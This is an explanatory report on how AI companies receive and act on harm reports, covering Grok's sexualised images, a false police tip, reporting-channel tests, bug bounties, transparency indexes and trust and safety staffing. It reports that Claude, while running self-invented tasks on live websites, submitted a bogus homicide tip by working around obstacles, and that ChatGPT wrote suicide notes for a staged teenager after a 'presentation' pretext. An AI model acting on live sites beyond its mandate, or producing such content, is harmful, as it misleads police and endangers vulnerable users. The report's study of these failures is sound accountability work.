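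Musk and X first blamed users and promised penalties for anyone who made illegal images. By 9 January most X users had to pay to generate or edit images with Grok, although the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Later that month X said it would stop people from creating images of real people in revealing clothing where that is illegal. PBS reported the restrictions on 16 January and a formal EU investigation into X on 26 January.

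Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the restrictions began found that its public account no longer produced as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them, even when reporters said that the subjects had not consented (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material remained available on the platform. These reports suggest that xAI had mainly limited access to the tool and left much of the model's behaviour unchanged, but the company has not published a review that would confirm or refute this.

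Stronger protection was technically possible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious if it finds any. He said these checks slow down responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December.

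After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build detection models for abuse and child safety, but people kept leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder. That is an exaggeration if even two people worked on safety, but it fits other accounts of how little influence they had.

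EU law should have started this process before the images appeared, because it requires very large platforms to identify the risks in their services each year. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's investigation was still open in December 2026.

### A false tip to the police

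The women whose photographs Grok altered could at least see the results on X. Someone harmed by an AI agent, which can act on websites without a person checking each step, may not know that AI was involved. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form to indicate that it might have information about a case.

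Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. They then found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This prevented harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no officer could notice the tip and complain, so only Anthropic could find the error, by examining its own records.

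The warning came 81 days after the false tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police department's complaint that it had heard nothing for months. Anthropic has not said which day it discovered the tip, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification. Better monitoring would speed up detection, while a deadline for telling anyone affected would speed up notification.

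Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after the warning. It groups the incidents into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified every government agency involved. It attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

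Part of the fault for the Philadelphia tip lay in the design of the exercise, because Anthropic had sent a model to random live pages with instructions to perform tasks there. The model's persistence does not explain the tip very well. Anthropic is addressing both the model's behaviour and the design of its tests. It is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has cut off live web access during internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access works immediately, whatever the model has learned, but it covers only Anthropic's own evaluations. The new training will have to prevent the same behaviour when customers use Claude.

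### Who decides, how long it takes and who hears back

| Route | Who decides on a change | Time taken | What the person who reported hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | Senior staff whom Altman asked to look into it; no final decision-maker named | About five months until GPT-5 | No replies on record |
| Public complaints about the April 2025 update | OpenAI; no individual named | Two days to a new system prompt, four to a full withdrawal | Public posts and a published review |
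| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Staff who choose and weight the reward signals | Until a later model update | Nothing about the individual rating |
| New rules for sensitive conversations | OpenAI, with mental health experts | About nine months from admitting the weakness to publishing results, with smaller updates in between | A public announcement |
| Investigators' findings at Anthropic | Threat intelligence staff and classifier builders | Not published | Anthropic may share findings with partners, governments or the public |
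| AI judges at OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Nothing on record; many users never complained |
| Public and regulatory pressure over Grok | xAI and X, with Musk closely involved by staff accounts | Eight days from the employee's reply to the first restriction; about seven months from the widely seen post of June 2025 | One public reply on X |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 81 days to tell police; retraining under way in October 2026 | Nobody had reported it; Anthropic told the police |

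The quickest changes withdrew or restricted something. OpenAI could restore an earlier version and xAI could put a feature behind a paywall, whereas teaching a model to behave differently took months. Publicity probably also helped. OpenAI acted within days when users publicly mocked HH, but took until August to replace the model after private emails about a more serious problem. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one bad update is easier to undo than a tendency that built up over several updates.

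Private reports have the least visible results. A person who sends one may help change a model without finding out, because staff combine reports with ratings, test results and their own searches, and often could not say which of these made the difference. OpenAI promises only to tell people "as appropriate" whether it acted on their report. No developer appears to have published a case in which a user reported harm privately and later learned that the report led to retraining.

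## Outside tests of reporting channels

Outsiders can test a reporting channel by sending in complaints and waiting for an answer. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's channel this way. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account for Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and made their connection appear to come from Ireland.

On 16 September the researchers held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes said the answer was for a presentation. ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for a dangerously restrictive diet. The next day the researchers picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately through OpenAI's online form, with "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. They then watched Mimi's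 inbox for two weeks. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI replied once, on 24 September, and did not say which report it was answering or offer any next steps.

OpenAI had promised little more than this, since it commits to telling people the outcome only "as appropriate". The DSA requires hosting services to confirm receipt of notices of illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. However, that duty may not cover private chats, and dieting advice can be harmful without being illegal.

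### Replies and action

All 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations. OpenAI may combine reports from the same person into a single case, and if so, it answered the only case it had, after a week. If the reports were instead independent, one reply would suggest a true reply rate between almost zero and about 25%, and even 25% would be poor. Twenty accounts with one report each would have been a much better test of how often OpenAI replies.

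The researchers also used their own definition of harm, which covered any answer that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or that presented such behaviour as positive or normal. OpenAI's reviewers might have disagreed about some of the 20, because ChatGPT had attached warnings to several answers or framed them as fiction. That could explain a decision to take no action, but a child who reports that a chatbot helped her plan her suicide should still get a reply.

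CCDH's claim on its page that OpenAI "fails to act" goes further than the evidence. The researchers could tell from their inbox whether OpenAI had replied, but not whether anyone had read the reports, changed a classifier or passed the conversations to the people who train the model. They had also switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's chats, a sensible precaution that makes the test a weaker guide to whether reports lead to retraining. The group's account includes no comment from OpenAI.

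Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers sent emails to many addresses and messages to LinkedIn profiles they had guessed. The company never replied, but it closed the database within about half an hour, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

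Allan Brooks had the opposite experience with OpenAI, whose support staff answered him but did not escalate his case. Counting replies can therefore make a company look better or worse than it is. Wiz could check for itself that the database had closed, but a parent who reports a chatbot's answer usually cannot check what happened next, so a reply matters more to the parent.

### How outside researchers report flaws

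Professional AI researchers also have trouble reporting the flaws they find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw. Some people post their discoveries on social media instead, where others can copy a dangerous technique before the developer has blocked it.

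Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The OpenAI form that Mimi's reports went through was the only one of the four developer channels in the comparison with neither a route to public disclosure nor an arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. It also collected fewer kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems.

Missing information slows repairs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model and version, how the person was using it, and where, because laws vary by location. Claude, for example, behaves differently in different modes and runs inside other companies' products. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A longer form would help the staff who investigate, but fewer people would finish it.

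A flaw can also affect several companies at once. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes five chatbots give instructions for self-harm. There is little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, so the researcher has to report the phrase to each company separately, and the flaw may remain in any chatbot whose developer isn't told.

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed borrowing from computer security, which has long had agreed ways to disclose flaws. They wanted standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for telling every affected company. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. It starts with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual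 abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and users can send the finished report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even when it is evidence for a report, so FLARE-AI does not accept it and directs people to the proper authorities. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, gave guidance on reporting such material.

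Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs. It could save a researcher from filling out four forms, but developers can still leave the report unread or unanswered. It is also better suited to people who think in terms of flaws and affected systems than to a frightened teenager.

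### Why bug bounties leave out most harmful answers

Companies often run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders who find faults in their products. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute collected the bounty terms of five of the six developers.

| Company | What the programme covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways past the classifiers for harmful biological questions; security faults | $35,000 |
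| OpenAI (April–June 2026) | Ways past GPT-5.5's safeguards on biological risks | $25,000 |
| Google | Listed types of AI vulnerability and abuse, such as a model taking "rogue actions" | $20,000 |
| Meta | Privacy and security faults, such as extracting training data | $30,000 |
| xAI | Conventional security faults; model behaviour is excluded | $20,000 |

None of these programmes appears to cover the answers Mimi received. Google sends people who find harmful content to separate channels, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

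The exclusions probably have practical causes. Engineers can usually reproduce a software fault, fix it and confirm that it is gone, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a harmful answer appears once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on the user's age and the rest of the conversation, and security staff have little training in judging this. Fixing the problem may also require months of retraining by another department.

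Paying for each harmful answer could also reward people repeatedly for finding the same weakness. Suppose a company offered $500 per answer, and its model produced one in every 10,000 attempts. Someone with a simple script could send a million prompts, collect 100 harmful answers and claim $50,000, although all 100 might come from the same weakness. OpenAI's biology bounty avoided this by reserving the full prize for the first person to find a single method that worked on all five of its test questions. Staff can check whether a method does this, and the company has to pay the full prize only once.

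These are good reasons not to pay for every harmful answer, but a company could still accept such reports without paying for them and set a deadline for handling them. xAI usually triages security reports within about a day and resolves them within about three weeks. Someone who noticed in mid-2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs could not have used that process, because xAI had excluded reports about how its model behaves.

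Bounties are also a poor source of public evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so a researcher who finds that a company handled a report badly may be unable to say so.

### What the indexes score

Two indexes grade AI companies partly on matters related to harm reports. Neither covers Microsoft, which declined to take part in one of them.

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. They gave one grade per domain, weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Three indicators are relevant here:

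- **Major Safety Incidents & Response**, new in 2026, covers publicly reported harm and what the company did about it.
- **Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications** covers a company's commitments and record on telling governments and other companies about serious incidents.
- **Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities** covers rewards for outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave.

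None of the 37 indicators covers how a company answers users' complaints or appeals. The indicators are also not graded individually. The incident indicator shares a domain with safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy and military use, so a company that responded badly to a death could partly make up for it with good benchmark results.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it had disclosed enough. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Seven indicators concern monitoring after release: a bug bounty, a policy for disclosing flaws, legal protection for researchers, separate procedures for reporting security incidents and misuse, coordination with governments, and user feedback. To earn the feedback point, a company must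 give users a way to submit comments and must summarise the main kinds it receives.

Five more indicators cover the acceptable use policy, including how the company enforces it and how often. Earlier editions also had indicators for whether companies explained their enforcement decisions and allowed appeals, but Wan and colleagues dropped them in 2025. As a result, neither index now measures whether a wrongly banned user can get an account back.

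| Company | Future of Life Institute: current harms | Future of Life Institute: information sharing | Wan and colleagues: monitoring after release | Wan and colleagues: acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ | 4 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| OpenAI | C | B- | 5 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Google | C | B- | 3 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Meta | D- | D+ | 2 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| xAI | F | D | 0 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

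OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic on monitoring has little to do with users who report harm. It comes entirely from the published terms of OpenAI's bug bounty, which would not have accepted Mimi's reports. Wan and colleagues write that OpenAI disclosed enough to score on only two of the 100 indicators where Anthropic did not, and just one of those, the bug bounty, is about monitoring. Anthropic also had a bounty but kept important terms private.

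The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI, Google and Meta prepared their own submissions, while the index team compiled the information for Anthropic and xAI. Across the index, companies that prepared their own submissions scored about twice as high on average as the others. That may be because they could supply facts that outsiders couldn't find, or because transparent companies are more willing to take part.

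For the 2024 index, OpenAI described how it identified and penalised misuse, but the equivalent 2025 document, for its o3 model, contained much less on enforcement. OpenAI describes enforcement elsewhere, including on its moderation page, so the lower score reflects what it disclosed for o3 and not necessarily a change in what its staff do.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that their official statements are true. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it has response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but an outsider cannot tell from this how often the company uses them. The index is also inconsistent in places. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the programme described in the detailed evidence is limited to privacy and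 security.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, rated the field's progress from 2025 to 2026 on four practices for after a model's release. It gave the lowest ratings to reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, with "moderate" progress among the leaders and "limited" progress elsewhere. It rated progress on sharing user feedback "moderate" for both groups.

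### Grading a document and testing a channel

Wan and colleagues were still finalizing their scores with companies in September 2025, when Mimi's reports were submitted. They gave OpenAI the best monitoring score of the five developers in the table, and OpenAI answered one report in 20 that month. Both results can be correct, because the index is based on disclosures. It can establish that a company has a form and has published something about the feedback it receives, but the company would earn the same point whether it answered every message or none. Similarly, xAI's zero shows that it disclosed very little but doesn't show how it treats complaints.

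Testing the channel comes closer to what users experience, but it is harder to do well. If each of the 20 staged reports took five minutes to review, together they would have taken 100 minutes of a reviewer's time, perhaps delaying a report from a real child. Anyone running a larger test would need to take this into account, and companies might learn to recognise the testers' accounts and treat them better.

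A fair comparison of developers would spread a modest number of reports over many accounts and several months. Some of the reports would complain about harmless answers, because otherwise a company that upheld every complaint without reading it would receive a perfect score. Testers could also repeat the original prompts later to see whether the model had improved, though they could not tell whether their reports were the reason.

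Finding out who read a report and what they did with it requires access to the company's records. The independent audits that the DSA will require of OpenAI could provide that access if they extend to private conversations.

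## Surveys and interviews of trust and safety workers

Reviewers and investigators know things that outsiders can't check, such as how long queues are and how often managers overrule staff. Since 2022, researchers, a professional association and a jobs network have questioned several hundred people in or close to the field. None of these groups reported how many participants had handled harm reports for a chatbot, so the results describe the occupation in general and not the six AI developers.

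### AI in moderation and investigation

The most detailed evidence on AI in trust and safety work comes from Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*. Between March 2024 and January 2025 they held five six-hour workshops with 43 experts from industry, civil society and academia in 15 countries. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. The researchers invited people they knew or whose expertise was public, and paid them to take part. To protect participants' identities, the paper gives few details about them and does not report how many worked for an AI developer.

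Four of the five authors work at Google, and the workshops took place in its offices. Participants knew this, so some may have held back criticism of the company.

Respondents said their workload was growing much faster than their resources. One child safety expert said that reports and other material to assess sometimes rose by a couple of hundred percent in a year, while resources stagnated. A 200% rise triples the number of cases, so the same staff have a third of the time for each.

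Participants wanted AI to flag harmful material, send the difficult cases to people and spare reviewers the worst images. They also hoped it would help with languages that few moderators speak. They disagreed about whether it could eventually judge coded or ambiguous messages by itself.

One participant feared that moderators would lose their jobs if software handled the easy cases well. Suppose software removes 900 obvious threats a day, while people examine 100 ambiguous messages and find 20 real threats. A manager who compares only the cost of each removal will think the people are slow and expensive, although the software would have missed all 20 threats. Another participant pointed out that easy cases also help train moderators and let a team discuss where its limits are.

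Participants and authors suggested using AI in investigations to group photographs of the same child, pick out the reports police can act on, and trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. These were mostly hopes, and the study did not measure whether such tools work. The organisers also encouraged optimism by asking participants to write a hopeful story about AI reducing harm in their field. The authors acknowledge that the workshop format may have influenced what people said.

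Kelley and colleagues conclude that a "significant barrier" separates what trust and safety analysts know from the skills needed to write prompts, fine-tune models and design AI agents. An analyst may recognise the code words used to sell abuse images but be unable to build a tool that finds them, while an engineer has the opposite problem. This conclusion is the authors' judgement, and they did not measure the gap. It may be narrower at AI developers, which employ both kinds of specialist and sometimes ask analysts for technical skills.

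AI developers' safeguards can also hinder child protection experts. A model that refuses every request combining children and abuse will refuse these experts' requests too. They may then turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify but which may be less secure. Kelley and colleagues suggest that developers give vetted specialists a separate form of access.

### Resources, authority and motives

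Shulruff and Menking conducted their interviews between June 2023 and July 2024, recruiting some participants at events. Most participants were or had been managers or directors, nearly three quarters had at least ten years' experience, and 35 lived in North America. The interviews are therefore a good source on how companies organise the work but a weaker one on what a new contract reviewer experiences. Shulruff and Menking do not list the participants' employers, and they say the interviews do not reflect the changes brought by generative AI.

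Interviewees said that colleagues elsewhere in their companies often saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products. Staff in regional offices had trouble reaching decision-makers, most of whom were in the United States. OpenAI has advertised for response analysts in Dublin, and an urgent case there could be delayed if it needs approval from someone in San Francisco outside working hours.

One investigator described having to decide which of perhaps six cases a day to deal with first, far fewer than the 72 a day in the earlier hypothetical review queue. Investigators handle fewer cases because they look for further evidence, while a reviewer may only read a conversation. A company that moved ten people from review to investigation could examine its worst cases more thoroughly but would get through far fewer cases overall.

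The most common motive interviewees gave was protecting users. Graham Denyer Willis (2023), who interviewed 64 people in the field and observed a group drawn from several companies, concluded that trust and safety workers mainly protect their employers. Both findings can be true if people join to help users but work under rules that put the company first. Interviews are better evidence of what workers want to do than of what they do when protecting users conflicts with protecting the company. Records of disputed cases, such as the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account, would be more useful evidence of how they act in those conflicts.

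For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. She had worked at Meta and Twitter, and when recruiting from industry she first approached people she knew, because taking part could put their jobs at risk. Participants described leaders who preferred launching products to reducing the risks of existing ones, and colleagues who burned out and left. The employers Blackwell names include Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the workshops took place months before ChatGPT's release.

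Rachel Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 20 people for *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025). According to Shulruff and Menking, the participants came from gaming companies, online marketplaces and AI platforms. It is unclear how many came from AI platforms, or from which ones.

Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes some of the interviewees. One suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections, while another argued that trust and safety work makes profits possible. Jackson uses the interviews to argue that these teams have lost influence, so the quotes he chose may be more negative than the interviews as a whole. *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, another interview study, similarly found that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly.

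These studies all found that trust and safety staff often have too little money or influence. But they mostly recruited through professional networks, so their participants may come from overlapping circles. The findings are good evidence that the problem is common in the field, but they cannot show whether it is better or worse at AI developers.

Numbers on budgets are scarcer. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* draws on 26 interviews with trust and safety leaders at platforms and other digital companies, and covers investment in staff and technology. Its percentages are not representative of the sector, according to the report. In a sample of 26, one person's answer changes a percentage by almost four points.

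### Pay and wellbeing

TSPA, the field's professional association, ran its first pay survey in 2024. The resulting *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report* draws on more than 500 respondents in over 30 countries, but TSPA's announcement of the results does not give the number who worked for AI developers. A second survey closed on 20 September 2026. According to TSPA's *2026 Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals* (2026), participation was voluntary and open to people unconnected to TSPA.

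Only about one in three respondents to TSPA's 2024 survey received benefits meant for the particular risks of the job, according to Zevo Health's *TrustCon Takeaways 3* (2025). The benefit they requested most often was mental health support. Although the figure comes from TSPA, Zevo Health sells wellbeing services to such teams and gains if employers worry about this result.

More benefits would not necessarily solve the problem. Some respondents found digital wellness programmes out of touch because they already spent their days looking at screens. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said she was free to take sick leave but felt that more people would see harmful material if she did. Having a colleague to cover her work would probably have helped her more than another app.

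Ruth Spence and colleagues (2023) interviewed moderators who review child abuse material and found that they saw tools meant to reduce their exposure as a hindrance. Blurring an image may make it less upsetting, but it can also hide the detail that identifies a child. Many of Kelley and colleagues' participants expected AI to make this work easier to bear, so it would be worth testing new tools with the people who review such images every day.

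Testing AI models has also exposed workers to abusive material in a new way. One participant in the child safety workshop had tried to make models produce such material, and found it hard to think like an abuser and then see the attempt succeed. AI developers need people to do this testing, and a wellbeing survey that covered only moderators would miss them.

### The labour market between social media and AI companies

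No survey appears to have measured how many people have moved from social media companies to AI developers. Job advertisements and a few staff biographies suggest that such moves happen, but they cannot show whether most new staff come from social media, policing, customer support or somewhere else.

The closest survey evidence comes from All Tech Is Human's *Decoding the Responsible Tech Job Market*, which analyses 200 responses from the nonprofit's pool of job seekers. Many were changing careers from fields such as public policy, law, design or government. Trust and safety, AI safety, and model testing were among the jobs that interested them most, and they wanted to know where non-engineers fit into AI companies. They complained more about finding suitable jobs and getting noticed than about pay.

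All Tech Is Human concludes that employers reject capable people because their previous job titles don't appear to match the role. That may be true, but the organisation works with Highspring, a recruitment company that would profit from helping employers find such people. The survey also recorded what job seekers wanted but not whom AI companies hired, and it does not show whether any respondent already worked at an AI company.

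Job advertisements suggest that the mix of skills is changing. Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites data from a specialist jobs board showing that about one in five new roles in 2025 were in policy and compliance, and that a significant share of these focused on overseeing AI. Many of these roles went to compliance professionals rather than people with long careers in trust and safety. An AI developer may therefore not hire an experienced moderator who has lost a job at a social media company, even if both employers call the work trust and safety.

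The job market also affects who answers surveys. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* reports that, after repeated layoffs at social media companies, some workers feared no other company would hire them if they spoke out. Blackwell's participants showed similar caution. Only one of the 16 who were named worked for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 who stayed anonymous.

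### Why a survey of professionals cannot give staffing levels

| Study | Date | Sample | Staff of the six AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | June–July 2022 | 33 people in workshops | Some from Google, Meta and Microsoft; none listed from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI |
| Shulruff and Menking | June 2023–July 2024 | 47 interviews | Not given |
| TSPA | 2024 | Over 500 survey responses | Not given |
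| Kelley and colleagues | March 2024–January 2025 | 43 people in workshops | Not given |
| Moran and colleagues | Published 2025 | 20 interviews | Some from AI platforms; companies and number unclear |
| All Tech Is Human | Spring 2026 | 200 survey responses | Not given |

TSPA's 2024 survey sample would be too small to estimate the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's team, even if TSPA published its respondents' employers. TSPA estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide, according to Blackwell, so about one in 200 answered the survey. A random sample of one in 200 workers would include, on average, one person from a 200-person team, but it would include none about 37% of the time. For a 20-person team, it would include none about 90% of the time, so finding no respondents from a company would be unsurprising in either case.

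Nonrandom sampling makes the problem worse. If a manager at one company shares the survey link and 15 people answer, while lawyers at another tell staff to ignore it, the first company's team will look larger even if it is a tenth the size of the second's. TSPA's membership list would not help either, because the association also admits job seekers, students and academics.

### Questions worth asking

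A useful survey would put the questions about staffing to the companies, which know how many people they employ and pay for through contractors:

- How many employees and how many contract reviewers examined user reports or automated flags last week, measured in full-time posts?
- How many were on duty at the quietest hour of the night?
- How many urgent cases missed their deadline, and how long did the slowest one wait?

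Other questions should go to every member of the teams, including contract reviewers:

- How many cases did you decide on your last working day, and how many needed more time than you had?
- In the past three months, did you recommend contacting the police or a family member, and did anyone overrule you?
- How often did you disagree with the software's decision about which cases were urgent?
- Has a case you handled led to a change in the model, and how did you find out?
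- Where did you work before this job?

An outside body would have to run the staff survey, since few people would tell their employer that its deadlines are unrealistic. It would also need a full staff list to report what share of each team replied. Anonymity protects people less in small teams, so it might have to combine answers from several companies. Readers would then not know which company had overruled its investigators.

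## How this compares with social media companies

Unlike AI developers, social media companies have published how many people review content. Facebook began publishing these figures in 2017, and since 2023 the DSA has required the largest platforms to report the number of their EU moderators by language. Over that time, the companies hired many reviewers and then began to replace them with software.

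### From a dozen people to tens of thousands

When Facebook passed 100 million users in 2008, about a dozen people moderated the site. Their guidance was little more than to remove whatever made them feel bad, according to Kate Klonick's legal study *The New Governors* (2018). Dave Willner, who later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, worked on that team and helped write Facebook's first detailed rules.

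Facebook hired on a large scale only after people had broadcast killings and suicides on its live video service. In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500. That autumn, as Congress questioned the company about Russian propaganda during the 2016 election, Facebook promised to increase its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000. By the end of 2018 it counted 30,000, about half of whom reviewed content.

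| Date | Facebook's content reviewers | Monthly users | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 12 | 100 million | 0.1 |
| May 2017 | 4,500 | 1.94 billion | 2.3 |
| End of 2018 | About 15,000 | 2.32 billion | 6.5 |

Most of these reviewers worked for outside firms. In September 2018 Selena Scola, a contract moderator in California, sued Facebook, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. The company agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators, or roughly $4,600 each before lawyers' fees, and to provide more counselling. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports that diagnosed the same disorder in more than 140 of them. The moderators had worked for Sama, whose workers also labelled text for OpenAI.

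In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave journalists and US authorities thousands of Facebook's internal documents. In one, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on Facebook and about 0.6% of the violence and incitement. Facebook objected that users rarely saw such posts, and said this was the measure that mattered. Haugen also told the Senate that the teams working on espionage and terrorism were consistently understaffed. Facebook had about 40,000 safety and security workers by then, so a company can have a very large safety workforce and still have too few people on particular teams.

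Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees within days. According to figures the company later gave Australia's online safety regulator, its trust and safety staff fell from 4,062 to 2,849 by May 2023, and the number of engineers among them fell from 279 to 55. The company also took 20% longer to respond to user reports about hateful posts, and 75% longer to respond to reports about direct messages. Meta, Facebook's parent company, cut about 21,000 jobs across the company in two rounds over the same winter.

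In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It also stopped using software to look for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes these as steps "to allow more speech" and reports progress in reducing mistakes. The campaign group Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to a document from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science. Both accounts could be right, since a company that removes far fewer posts will remove fewer by mistake but also leave up more posts that break its rules.

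Meta went further in March 2026, when it said it would rely less on outside moderators over the next few years and more on AI and its own employees, as The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported. Accenture is among the firms that have supplied those moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In May Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critical article from a digital rights group. By then or soon afterwards, language models had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, according to heise online's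 *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

TikTok also cut its trust and safety staff in July 2026, for the second year running, with job losses in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that layoffs at the two companies affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and that the companies moved some of the work elsewhere.

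### Staff per million users

TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026 and 189 million monthly users there, according to Social Media Today. That is 19.8 moderators per million users. Two years earlier, TikTok had 6,354 EU moderators, slightly more than in late 2023, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). The workforce has since shrunk by 41%.

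Meta's ratio is harder to work out because the same people moderate Facebook and Instagram. Social Media Today found that Meta had about 5,900 EU moderators in its latest report, down from about 7,700 in March. Facebook had 264 million EU users and Instagram had 297 million. Meta therefore had between 10.5 moderators per million users, if nobody used both platforms, and 19.9, if every Facebook user also used Instagram. That is probably fewer per person than TikTok had.

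These averages conceal large differences between languages. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), covering January to June 2025, lists reviewers by language and users by country:

| Language and country | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Facebook users in the country | Reviewers per million Facebook users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain | 3,045 | 27.1 million | 112 |
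| Italian, Italy | 343 | 36.5 million | 9.4 |
| Polish, Poland | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 |
| Danish, Denmark | 23 | 4.4 million | 5.2 |

Meta's Spanish and Portuguese teams cover content from around the world, so their size doesn't make Spain twenty times better protected than Poland. They make up about two thirds of the reviewers on the list, and the EU total would be far smaller without them. But the list also leaves out about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who judge material such as nudity, for which language hardly matters.

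A ratio is also a poor measure of workload. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6.1 million removals for people, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators handle more cases than that because they also review videos they decide to leave up.

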